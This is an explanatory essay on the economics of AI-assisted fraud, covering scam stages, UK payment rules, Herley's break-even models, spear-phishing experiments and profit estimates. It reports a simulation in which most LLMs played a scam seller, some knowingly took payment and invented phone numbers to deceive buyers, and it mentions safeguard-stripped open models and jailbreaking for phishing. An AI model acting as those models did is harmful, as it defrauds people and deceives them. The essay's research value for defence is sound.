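# How AI changes the cost of fraud and scams, and whether defensive spending can keep pace

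## How scams make money and which AI tools they use

A scam is a fraud in which a criminal deceives the victim into sending money or giving away information. Swartz, Marwick and Larson note in *ScamGPT* (2025), a primer on AI and fraud, that scams have followed every new means of communication, from the telegraph to email. In phishing, the scammer poses as a trusted sender to get a click, a password or a payment. Spear phishing is phishing written for one named recipient. In advance-fee fraud, the scammer promises a large sum in return for a smaller upfront payment. In business email compromise, the scammer redirects a company's payment with a message that appears to come from a colleague or supplier. In romance-baiting, the scammer feigns intimacy for weeks, then draws the victim into a fake investment.

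All of these schemes used to need people to write the messages, research the targets and hold the conversations. Four kinds of AI tool can now do part of that work. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can write messages and hold a conversation. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as search or email. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, and a few minutes of recorded audio is enough to make one. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio recording in which a person appears to do or say something they never did.

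Does AI make fraud cheaper to commit, and if so, can banks, firms and customers afford to defend against it? Both answers depend on which parts of a scam take the most work.

### The stages of a scam

In an invented case, a gang sells shares in a nonexistent gold fund. One of its victims is Helen, a retired teacher in Leeds with some savings.

Swartz and colleagues distinguish scams that reach many people from scams that concentrate on a few rich targets. In 2023, deepfake videos of Elon Musk promoted a false trading platform on Facebook to tens of thousands of viewers, none of whom the scammers had researched. The scammers who faked a video call with executives of the design firm Arup had to study the company closely, and an employee sent them about $25 million in 15 transfers. Such research used to be worthwhile only when scammers could steal a large sum. An AI agent can now search social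 media and compile a file on a widow's old school, hobbies and late husband for very little money, so scammers may find it worthwhile to research someone with only a modest pension. Swartz and colleagues describe a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and took only $750 from the victim.

Next, the gang contacts Helen for the first time, posing as "Daniel", an investment adviser, in a message about her old school. Before AI, the gang would have needed a fluent English writer, a web designer for the fund's site and a supply of photographs. Now an LLM writes the message and the site's code, and an image generator makes Daniel's portrait. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, describes how AI translation and culturally credible impersonation also let criminals enter new countries at low cost. Commercial models have safeguards against such use, but the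 consultancy BCG notes that versions of open models with the safeguards removed typically appear within days of release. The gang still needs accounts, phone numbers or advertising space to reach Helen.

Persuasion takes the most labour. Swartz and colleagues cite call centres in Israel, Georgia, Spain and Bulgaria whose hundreds of employees took nearly $300 million from more than 30,000 people in three years. They also describe compounds where trafficked workers run romance-baiting scams for 12 to 18 hours a day under threat of beatings. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study based on interviews with insiders, provides the best evidence on how such operations use AI. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI reported daily use of ChatGPT. Operators copied text between the victim's chat and the model, and used face-swapping software in short video calls to convince victims that the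 persona was real. The work was still mostly done by people typing scripted text, though the syndicates were increasingly automating the first approach and the early stages of building trust.

AI can go quite far towards replacing the person on a single scam phone call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system that Figueiredo and colleagues built from an LLM, speech synthesis and a telephone connection. In controlled experiments it held calls by itself and extracted sensitive information at substantial rates. Weeks of conversation with Helen are a harder task. BCG estimates that agents able to run scams from start to finish could cut the cost by 90% or more. It judged that models could not "do this quite yet" but expected scammers to have such agents within a couple of years. The 90% is a forecast, and some cost would remain. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether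 LLMs will run a marketplace scam, points out that an AI-run scam still uses tokens (the units of text by which AI use is metered) on every exchange. Whether the scam recovers that cost depends on how many of the people who reply ever send money.

Other evidence suggests slower adoption. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that talk of deepfakes for commercial fraud was largely speculative and that users disagreed about whether voice cloning worked. One user complained that a complicated question was enough to expose the AI. These findings may differ from those of the interview study because forum users and compound managers are different populations. The syndicates in the interview study employed their own AI specialists, which a lone fraudster cannot do.

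Helen then sends £500, watches a false balance rise on the fund's site, and sends three larger sums, £20,000 in all. This pattern is typical. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counted 57,213 payments across 14,893 investment scam cases in 2025, or just under four per case. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* also notes that the small early payments may not look unusual to a bank. British banks check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account, and show warnings before a transfer, but neither helps much once the customer trusts the payee. Because Helen makes the transfers herself, AI contributes to this stage mainly through its use in earlier stages.

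Moving the money is the stage that AI changes least. The gang cannot receive £20,000 in its own name, so it uses a money mule, a person whose account receives stolen money and passes it on. Someone has to recruit the mule, or buy an account from a criminal marketplace, and then turn the balance into cash or cryptocurrency before a bank freezes it. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), a paper on using AI to draw information out of scammers, reports that fast payment systems and rapid laundering limit the recovery of stolen money. It also notes that scammers screen the people they talk to, partly to avoid exposing fragile infrastructure. Mule accounts are fragile in this sense, because a gang loses the use of one once an investigator identifies it.

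Gangs recruit bank customers as mules, then lose some of them when banks intervene. UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded 12,438 mules disrupted in 2025. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection and wrote a foreword to the UK Finance report, describe one use of AI at this stage, in which criminals use deepfakes to pass the identity checks for a new account. The forum study also found some discussion of this. An account opened this way still has to get past the bank's later monitoring. If talking to victims becomes nearly free but getting accounts does not, the supply of accounts could become the limit on how much a gang can steal.

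### Authorised and unauthorised fraud

Banks and courts sort fraud by whether the account holder consented to the payment. Helen consented, so hers is authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the account holder is tricked into making the payment. In unauthorised fraud, a thief takes money from an account or card without the holder's consent, for example by buying a phone with card details stolen from a shop's database.

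UK Finance further divides APP fraud by whether the victim paid the intended recipient. Helen paid the firm she meant to pay, but the firm was crooked, which UK Finance calls a malicious payee case. A house buyer who means to pay a solicitor but follows a criminal's false account details has suffered malicious redirection. A check on the payee's name can catch a redirected payment but does little against a crooked payee.

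In some scams, it is unclear whether the victim authorised the payment. For example, a caller posing as the bank may tell a customer that her account is under attack and ask her to read out a one-time code, the short number that a bank texts to confirm a login or payment. If she does, the caller uses the code to take her money.

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 she must have consented to the payment itself, in the form agreed with her bank. Reading out a code in the belief that it will secure the account does not amount to that. The bank can still refuse a refund if she was grossly negligent, meaning that she seriously disregarded an obvious risk. Three rulings by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, show how much turns on the details:

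- In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5783052*, a customer gave a caller a code and her app passcode and lost £3,407.17. The ombudsman found the caller's story plausible in the circumstances and ordered a full refund.
- In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5822509*, the customer lost £4,400, of which her payment firm recovered £39.25. An investigator first treated the payment as authorised. The ombudsman disagreed, but found gross negligence: after an earlier scam the firm had given her a password by which to recognise its staff, and this caller could not supply it. The firm should also have questioned so unusual a payment, so she got back half of the remaining loss.
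- In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6261371*, a company director read out a code without reading the message around it, a few weeks after his bank had warned him about this very trick. The £7,000 payment was unauthorised, and the company got nothing back.

Other countries define authorised payments differently. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a scammer makes it with a code obtained by tricking the customer, and the customer's negligence cannot increase her liability. FSCL, a New Zealand dispute scheme, tells consumers that entering a code confirms that the transaction is authorised.

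Losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud show only part of AI's effect, because UK Finance classes card payments made with codes that customers were tricked into sharing as unauthorised fraud. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a customer to make a transfer, the loss counts as APP fraud, but if the scammer uses the same voice to get a card code, it counts as card fraud.

### What fraud costs, and to whom

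"The cost of fraud" can mean at least four different things. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, provides the standard way to separate them. The UK Ministry of Defence requested the paper after widespread disbelief at a report for the Cabinet Office that put the cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion a year.

Criminal revenue is what the criminals take in before expenses, here £20,000. If AI halves the gang's wage bill, revenue from Helen stays the same but profit rises.

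Direct losses are what the victim suffers, which for Helen means the £20,000, the hours spent sorting out her accounts, and her distress. Anderson and colleagues include distress in the definition but generally leave it out of their totals because it is so hard to measure. If Helen's bank refunds her, the bank bears the loss instead. UK Finance therefore reports gross losses, which include money that a bank later recovers.

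Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. Helen's neighbours may hear her story and give up online banking, and the bank then has to keep more branch staff.

Defence cost is the money and time that banks, firms and customers spend on prevention. It covers fraud detection software, staff training, police work and the nuisance of false positives, such as legitimate payments that a bank blocks.

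Anderson and colleagues calculate what a crime costs society by adding the cost of defence to the direct and indirect losses. They leave out criminal revenue because victims' losses already include it.

Anderson and colleagues found that the balance between criminals' takings, indirect losses and defence costs varies enormously by type of crime. For tax and welfare fraud, defence and enforcement cost much less than the amounts stolen. For payment card fraud, defence costs were roughly equal to losses, while the business lost through fear of fraud was several times higher. For newer online crimes, such as fake antivirus software, indirect losses and defence costs together were at least ten times what the criminals earned. In 2010, for example, the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1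 billion on spam prevention. Even if the other two thirds earned at the same rate, prevention would have cost more than a hundred times what the spammers earned. Anderson and colleagues concluded that governments and firms should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and far more on catching criminals.

The 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, reached much the same result. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. New computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defence against the platforms behind online crime cost tens of dollars. Clayton (2020), a co-author of both studies, gave the 2012 headline figures as about 10 cents a person for "cybercrime" and about $100 for defence. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and he and his colleagues did not add up the table in the 2012 paper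 because they feared people would quote the total without the caveats.

The spam ratio is a poor guide to a scam like Helen's. Spam earned very little per message and annoyed everybody, whereas in APP fraud the criminal receives nearly everything the victim sends. Online banking fraud is a closer comparison. The 2012 table puts worldwide losses to phishing and malware at about $690 million a year and the cost of the banks' technical countermeasures at about $1 billion. These estimates are uncertain and come from different years, but they imply roughly $1.50 of countermeasures for every dollar lost. In a summary of the 2019 update on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers named business email compromise and APP fraud as growth areas. Both depend on a convincing message or conversation, which is the part of the work that LLMs make cheaper.

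## Advance-fee fraud and the cost of replies that lead nowhere

In advance-fee fraud, sending the first message costs almost nothing, but answering the replies is expensive. The best-known version is the "419" email, named after the article of the Nigerian criminal code on fraud. The scammer writes to a very large number of people about a fortune stuck abroad and offers each a share. The scammer must then coax anyone who replies, by email and sometimes by phone, into paying a fee that will supposedly release the money. Most people who reply drop out before paying, and the hours spent on these false positives are the scam's main expense.

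### Why an implausible story can pay

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley set out to explain why so many of these emails mention Nigeria. On one website that catalogued them, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% gave some other West African country. Many people already associated Nigeria with scams, so it seemed about the worst country a scammer could name. Herley did not think stupidity could explain the choice, because the scam takes skill in manipulation, and someone who can invent a dead minister and a secret deposit box can also invent a Swiss address.

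In his explanation, emails are nearly free to send, so the scammer loses almost nothing when people ignore them. Answering replies takes work, and the scammer cannot tell at first which of the people replying will pay. A man who corresponds for two weeks and then backs out after asking his bank takes as much work as one who sends the money.

The wording of the first email is the scammer's main chance to influence who replies. A ludicrous story puts off people who have seen it before, search for it online or mention it to a sensible relative. The few who still reply are unusually likely to pay. Herley argues that a more believable email would bring in more replies and more paying victims but less profit, because the extra conversations would cost more than the extra victims paid.

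Herley deduced this from a model and did not compare the returns on differently worded emails. He calls the ideal target "gullible", but *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, cites linguistic research on the emails by Ottenheimer, who said the victims were mainly well-educated westerners such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. If she is right, "gullible" is a poor description, and it is harder to explain why an absurd story would select for such people. Herley's argument about cost requires only that people who answer a strange email pay more often than people who answer an ordinary one, whatever their education, but he had no data on whether they do.

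### The break-even condition

Let C be the cost of a conversation, G the amount a paying victim yields, and d the conversion rate, here the share of repliers who pay. The average reply brings in d × G and costs C, so the scam makes money only if

d > C/G.

Herley writes the condition in the equivalent form d > C/(G + C), because his G is the gain left after subtracting the cost of the conversation.

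In one of Herley's examples, an attempt costs $20. If each victim yields $2,000, the scam breaks even when 1% of repliers pay. If an LLM cuts the cost of the conversation to $0.20, the break-even rate falls to 0.01%, or one replier in 10,000.

The lower cost also changes which email a scammer should send. Suppose a scammer can send a million people either a far-fetched story or a plausible one, and that a victim of either yields $2,000. The numbers of replies and payers here are invented:

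| Story | Replies | Payers | Conversion rate | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $0.20 a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched | 100 | 2 | 2% | $2,000 | $3,980 |
| Plausible | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | −$160,000 | $38,000 |

If each conversation costs $20, the scammer loses heavily with the plausible story and does better with the absurd one. The plausible story earns almost ten times as much as the absurd one if the cost falls to $0.20.

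In practice a scammer can choose from a whole range of stories and targets, and Herley's model covers this too. It treats the scammer as someone who ranks people by how likely they are to pay and works down the list. Moving down the list adds some payers and many more non-payers. The scammer should stop when the share of all payers gained by going further, divided by the share of all non-payers gained, falls to

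(1 − v)/v × C/G,

where v is the share of the whole population who would pay and G is now the net gain.

In one of Herley's examples, the scammer can tell a payer from a non-payer 90% of the time, nets nine times the cost of a failed attempt from each success, and faces a population in which one person in 100 would pay. The most profitable plan is to pursue 34% of the payers and 1.3% of everyone else. If the cost of an attempt falls by a factor of 11 relative to the gain, the most profitable plan under the same formula is to pursue about 82% of the payers and 18% of everyone else. The scammer then has 2.4 times as many victims but engages more than 11 times as many people. The figures depend on how well the scammer can rank people. In this example, most of the additional conversations are with people who lose time but no money, and figures for stolen money don't include that lost time.

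### What cheaper conversation makes profitable

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan applied Herley's argument to LLMs in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023). They argued that the labour of persuasion, not the number of replies, limited scams run by people. With an LLM, one scammer with a laptop could hold hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, and could therefore use a subtler story that more people would believe. They added that an LLM's tendency to make things up with confidence, a fault in most uses, would help it respond to whatever a target wrote. The article was a forecast and offered no data on actual scams.

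*I Do Intend to Deliver* measures the cost of one small advance-fee scam. In each conversation, the same LLM played both the buyer and a seller who was giving away patio furniture online. The seller asked for a $70 delivery fee, either all in advance or half in advance and half on delivery. Ten models held 120 conversations each, and the buyer paid in 61% of the 1,200. Running both sides cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents a conversation.

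If each chat costs 1.5 cents (C) and each payment brings in $70 (G), the scam breaks even when about one replier in 4,700 pays. If a person wrote the messages and each chat took $1 of their time, one in 70 would have to pay. The 61% success rate is weak evidence of real conversion rates, because the prompts told every simulated buyer to want the furniture and to accept a delivery fee. The 1.5-cent cost is probably also too low for a 419 scam, because half of the successful chats were over by the third turn and a story about a frozen inheritance takes much longer to tell.

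Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 conversations, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to take payment only when the furniture arrived. But eight of the ten models played the seller almost every time, and in 133 conversations the model recognised the scam and took the money anyway. A scammer who meets a refusal can try another model, so refusals add little to C as long as some models comply.

Cheaper conversations also make smaller thefts profitable. If 1% of conversations succeed, a scammer who spends $20 on each must take an average of $2,000 from each victim to break even, while one who spends $0.20 needs only $20. Scammers who put effort into each target have had to favour the rich, and an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, points out that this works only if wealth is visible to outsiders and concentrated among a few people. A scammer who pays cents per conversation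 doesn't need to know who is rich and can talk to everyone who answers.

The same reasoning applies to groups in which few people would ever pay, perhaps because the scam is well known there. If one in 5,000 people who reply pays $2,000, a scammer spends $100,000 per victim when each conversation costs $20, but only $1,000 when each costs $0.20.

Lower costs also help beginners. Herley points out that a scam can be profitable on average and still bankrupt the scammer. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a single victim. He calls this a Catch-22 because the scammer needs victims to learn how to recognise them. At $0.20 an attempt, the same $10,000 pays for 50,000 conversations, enough for about 50 victims on average, and 500 failures cost only $100. The scammer can then afford to try many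 stories and keep the ones that work.

Scammers can get most of the saving without full automation by using an LLM, instead of the absurd story, to screen out people who are unlikely to pay. Suppose the LLM answers every reply for $0.20 and passes the most promising 5% to a person, at a further cost of $20 each. The average cost per reply is then $1.20, and the scam breaks even at a conversion rate of 0.06%, provided the LLM has not discarded anyone who would have paid.

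### Limits on cashing out, competition and suspicion

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley asked why so many internet users ignored basic security advice and came to no harm. They concluded that someone who attacks people in bulk has to profit on average, so a trick that works on one person may never be used because it would lose money when tried on a million.

The version of the paper printed in Schneier's collection *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013) uses the example of people whose bank password is their dog's name. Suppose 1% of people do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. A thief then gets into one account for every million people tried. If 100 thieves have the same idea, they all get into the same account, and each can expect a hundredth of its balance.

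AI weakens part of this explanation, because an AI agent can cheaply do research such as finding a million dogs' names. But Florêncio and Herley also give reasons why attacks fail that have little to do with the cost of labour. Banks stop some of the payments, attackers compete for the same victims, and criminals may have better opportunities elsewhere.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley argues that turning access into money is much harder than it looks. The supply of money mules limits how much thieves can make from stolen passwords, because banks can reverse most transfers and each mule can be used only once or twice. Advance-fee fraud is less exposed to this limit because the victim sends the money willingly and the scammer can ask for irreversible payment. The scammer still needs somewhere to receive the money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* leaves this step out, since the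 researcher gave the LLM its payment details and did not count the cost of opening accounts or posting listings.

If mules and launderers take half of every payment, G is halved and the required conversion rate doubles, from 0.01% to 0.02% in the earlier example. That is small compared with a hundredfold fall in C. A fixed cost per payment has a larger effect on small scams. If receiving and laundering a payment costs $25, a $20 fee loses money even when conversation is free. And if a gang's accounts can take only 50 payments a week before banks close them, cheaper conversation cannot raise that limit. The gang would do better to use its LLM to look for 50 people who will pay more, which works against the shift towards smaller sums.

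LLMs let every scammer hold conversations at little cost, but scammers are all looking for the same people, and someone who has just lost her savings to one has nothing left for the next. *Small World*, a paper on attackers who pursue the same victims, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone, and that the loss grows as victims become rarer. Scammers who use LLMs to target groups with few potential payers are therefore moving to where competition reduces their income most.

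Scammers can put their effort into other kinds of scam instead of advance-fee fraud. An LLM that can discuss a frozen inheritance can also discuss a romance or an investment, and those scams may bring in more money per victim. By reducing the work of conversation, LLMs could therefore increase fraud as a whole while 419 emails decline.

The effect of public suspicion depends on when it sets in. People who immediately delete a suspicious email cost the scammer nothing, and Herley argues that the scammer wants them to drop out. Someone who becomes suspicious after 20 messages is expensive if a person wrote the scammer's replies, but not if an LLM did. Suspicion would have to reduce the conversion rate a hundredfold to cancel out a hundredfold fall in C.

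In the simulated furniture sale, wary buyers paid about a quarter as often as the others. Three of the four types of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the LLM went along with the scam. The fourth, who would pay only a seller they could trace, paid in 21%. Some models got round even this buyer by inventing an identity. Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer, who paid every time. The simulated buyers could not ring the number, but a real buyer could have done so and found that it did not work, because all the phone numbers the models invented were in the range reserved for fiction. An LLM can answer further questions in the chat for a fraction of a cent, so a check made outside the chat protects a buyer much better than asking more questions.

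Herley also proposed that defenders deliberately add to the scammer's false positives. Volunteers called scambaiters already did this by hand, mostly for sport, by luring scammers into pointless correspondence. He calculated that making real victims ten times rarer among the apparent targets could cut the number of victims a thousandfold. LLMs make this cheaper too, and *The Imitation Game* (2025) describes LURE, a system that uses them to converse with scammers, and reports that infiltrating and disrupting chat-based scams this way is feasible.

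Decoys work by wasting the scammer's effort, so they become less effective as AI makes each conversation cheaper. Take a scam in which 1% of genuine repliers pay $2,000. At $20 a conversation, the scam breaks even, and one decoy for every genuine replier would double its costs and put it at a heavy loss. At $0.20, defenders would need 99 decoys for every genuine replier to bring it down to break-even. Decoys can still help gather evidence, such as the details of the accounts a gang uses.

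### Evidence of use by criminals

It is much less clear how many advance-fee scammers already use LLMs to hold conversations. *I Do Intend to Deliver* shows that many current models will do the work and what it costs, but it is a simulation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* has direct evidence from interviews with insiders at criminal operations, but their business was romance-baiting. The daily work is similar enough that a gang with an LLM for one could easily use it for the other. Small advance-fee scams arguably have more to gain, because scammers who take $70 from each victim usually can't afford human operators, while those who take tens of thousands of dollars can.

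These studies provide little evidence about advance-fee fraud in particular. Neither measures the conversion rate, the cost of a conversation or the money made per victim in a working advance-fee operation, so the size of the effect still has to be estimated.

By Herley's argument, if LLMs are taking over the conversations, the far-fetched stories in scam emails should give way to ordinary ones, such as a delivery charge or a deposit on a flat. Researchers could look for this shift. Better spelling and grammar would be weaker evidence, since a scammer can use an LLM to polish the first email and still answer every reply by hand.

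## Phishing by email and text message

In phishing, unlike in advance-fee fraud, most of the scammer's work comes before the victim responds. The message links to a fake login or payment page, and a victim who enters a password or card number there has given the scammer something to use or sell. The scammer may never have to converse with the victim. A better message therefore helps the scammer mainly by raising the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link.

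Spear phishing, in which each message is tailored to its recipient, draws more clicks than sending everyone the same text, but it stayed rare because attackers had to research each target. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches. Two teams have tested AI-written spear phishing on real recipients, and one got more than five times the click rate of the other.

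### Two experiments with real recipients

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The recruits stated their affiliation and field of work and expected "targeted marketing emails". The researchers split them at random into four groups of about 25:

- One group got a generic email adapted from real spam, and 12% clicked.
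- One group got an email by human experts offering a place on a research project, and 54% clicked.
- For one group, an AI agent searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote the email without help. Again 54% clicked.
- For the last group, a person could correct the agent's work before it went out, and 56% clicked.

The agent's profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. The researchers did the same research and writing by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target. The agent did it for about four cents.

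In groups this small, a single click moves the rate by four percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around the AI result runs from about 35% to 71%. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, so the study compares individual AI emails with a good human template. That group's result is also harder to interpret because a formatting mistake spread the link over several lines in 11 of its 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

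Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test on 7,741 staff at a German university, TU Braunschweig, as part of its regular security training. Given only an email address, the software searched the web for it, summarised what it found about the person and wrote an email from an invented but plausible sender, such as a conference organiser. Of the 3,310 people who were sent an AI-personalised email, 330 (10.0%) clicked. The click rate for generic emails was 3.9%, with little difference between those written by a person and those written by an LLM. A security researcher also wrote individual emails to 100 staff, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each, and 24.2% of those who received one clicked. The AI-personalised emails cost less than $0.03 each, including the search and the rental of a graphics processor.

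Personalisation raised the click rate by about 70% compared with generic emails sent to staff who had a public profile. About 600 such staff got a generic email, and roughly 6% of them clicked. The researchers describe the AI result as almost triple the generic click rate, but most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the software had found nothing online, and those staff clicked less often in general.

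### Why the click rates differ

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers, all students or researchers | 7,741 academic, technical and office staff |
| What they expected | Marketing emails | A phishing exercise within weeks |
| Starting information | Affiliation and field of work | Email address |
| Models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Small open models on the researchers' own hardware |
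| Generic emails | 12% | 3.9% |
| AI-personalised emails | 54% | 10.0% |
| Human-written targeted emails | 54%, one text for the group | 24.2%, individual texts |

Even on the generic email, Heiding's recruits clicked three times as often as the university staff, so much of the gap is probably not due to AI. The recruits had signed up to receive emails, and many were at a stage of life when they would welcome an offer of research work. The university staff had received training material a week before the first phishing email and had been told to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them.

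The rest of the gap may come from the quality of the emails. Knowing a person's field and employer makes it much easier to find the right person online, and Heiding's team used stronger models. Czybik and colleagues used small local models, partly for privacy and partly because a careful criminal might avoid a commercial service that can monitor its users. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles.

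Ordinary spam filters blocked none of Heiding's AI-written emails, though the team had already dropped several generic emails that filters stopped in pilot tests. The German university deliberately let all the emails through its filter, so its click rates don't account for filtering. For staff who have had some training, 10% is the better estimate. The 54% figure shows what can happen when the target has no reason to be suspicious and the offer suits them, which a scammer would try to arrange.

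Both teams used models that are now well out of date. Heiding's team used models from 2024, and the German study used open models of about the same age. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study by Heiding and others, emails written by GPT-4 still did worse than those written by people trained in persuasion. Czybik and colleagues give that study's best click rates as 44% for the LLM and 79% for the human method. A year later, Heiding's team would have left 71% of the AI emails unchanged, up from 25% in 2023.

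The models of 2026 can also hold a conversation, as they did in the simulated furniture sale, so a phishing email can now lead into a chat if the target hesitates and writes back. Current models would probably beat 10% in a repeat of the German test. Rates above the human result of 24.2% are also possible, since the human author had only seven minutes for each target.

### How much personal detail helps

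In the German study, staff with the most public information online were the least likely to click on AI-personalised emails. They clicked on 6.3%, barely more than similar colleagues clicked on generic emails, while staff with little or moderate public information clicked on about 12%. Czybik and colleagues found that their models paraphrased long profiles loosely and lost the specific facts, whereas a short profile gave the model little to use except the two or three details that mattered. Better models may not have this weakness.

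A scammer doesn't need much material to personalize a phishing email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used public Instagram posts from 200 people to measure how much each further post added to what a model could learn about them. Most of the information came from the first five posts, and the researchers concluded that 10 to 15 were enough. The emails used only one or two facts about the person, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model made up most of the other names and places. In a user study, people found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails. The researchers did not send the emails to the targets, so the study did not measure click rates.

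In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of personal detail in phishing emails. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs, had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each worker, and asked the workers how they would respond. When an email mentioned only the workplace, workers said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. Adding a name and job title raised this to 36.4%, and adding job responsibilities made almost no difference (36.3%). Also adding a colleague's name and a shared project raised it to 43.0%. The workers knew that every email was fake, so these percentages can't be treated as real click rates, but the comparison between levels of detail is still informative.

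Detail made the emails more convincing when it fitted the person's working life. One worker dismissed an email about lesson plans because the job involved none. Others said that a real request would have come by phone or on Microsoft Teams. A wrong guess can therefore expose a scam that might have gone unnoticed in a vaguer message. As the emails became more personal, fewer of the workers who would not have clicked said they would report the message, and more said they would delete it. A security team that relies on staff reports would then hear about fewer of the most personal attacks.

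Scammers often target older people. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The rate per email was 12 out of 268, or 4.5%, close to the generic rate among the German staff. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so its results don't establish whether AI made a difference. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

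### What an hour of phishing earns

Heiding and colleagues also estimated whether AI phishing pays better than an ordinary job. Let p be the click rate, q the conversion rate (here the share of clicks that end in money), m the payoff from each success, C the cost of computing and sending one email, t the hours of labour per email, and w the hourly wage the scammer gives up. The profit per hour is

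(p × q × m − C)/t − w.

As with advance-fee fraud, the calculation compares income with cost, but it shows labour separately. The payoff of $136 is an industry estimate. Nobody has good data on how many phishing clicks lead to a theft, so the researchers used the median conversion rate of legitimate online marketing, 2.35%. Sending an email costs one cent, and the AI adds four cents. The wage is either the American average of $34.55 an hour or a global average of $2.25.

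A fully automated email then brings in 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72, and leaves $1.67 after costs. If each email takes one minute of labour, a scammer can send 60 an hour and earn about $100, which is $66 more than the American wage. The table shows the same calculation for the other emails and for the two click rates from the German study.

| Email | Click rate | Labour per email | Earned per email before labour | Hourly profit, US wage | Hourly profit, global wage |
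|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 11.5% | 15 min | $0.36 | −$33 | −$1 |
| Human expert | 54.2% | 30 min | $1.72 | −$31 | $1 |
| AI | 53.8% | 1 min | $1.67 | $66 | $98 |
| AI with human help | 56.0% | 4 min 24 s | $1.74 | −$11 | $21 |
| AI, German study | 10.0% | 1 min | $0.27 | −$18 | $14 |
| Human, German study | 24.2% | 7 min | $0.76 | −$28 | $4 |

The row for AI emails with human help differs from the published results. Heiding and colleagues report profits of $7 at the American wage and $40 at the global wage, which do not follow from their average time of 4 minutes 24 seconds. They may have averaged the hourly profits of individual emails.

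At the 10% click rate, a profit of $66 an hour at American wages becomes a loss of $18. The loss comes entirely from labour, because each email brings in 27 cents but takes a minute of work that costs 58 cents in the United States. At the global wage, the scammer still makes $14 an hour, several times that wage. If the software really needs no supervision, the scammer keeps the 27 cents wherever they live.

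The table probably exaggerates AI's lead over human experts. Heiding and colleagues count 30 minutes of labour for every expert email, but in their experiment the experts wrote one text and sent it to 24 people. That works out to 75 seconds of labour per email, and at that rate the expert earns about $48 an hour above the American wage. The researchers argue, reasonably, that one text would not suit a larger and more varied group. AI's advantage is that it can write a suitable text for each of 10,000 strangers.

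The estimate also makes generic phishing look less profitable than it is by counting 15 minutes of labour per email, when nobody spends that long on each copy of a bulk email. Without labour costs, a generic email with a 3.9% click rate earns about 11 cents. A personalised one with a 10% click rate earns 27 cents. Personalisation would then more than double a gang's income from a fixed list of addresses.

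Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the software costs another $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. At the click rate they measured and the global wage, the scammer recovers that cost after 9,878 targets. At a 10% click rate, it takes about 69,000. The conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to money, matters just as much. At 0.6%, the lowest rate the researchers considered, an email with a 10% click rate brings in slightly less than it costs to send, so the scammer never recovers the cost of the software.

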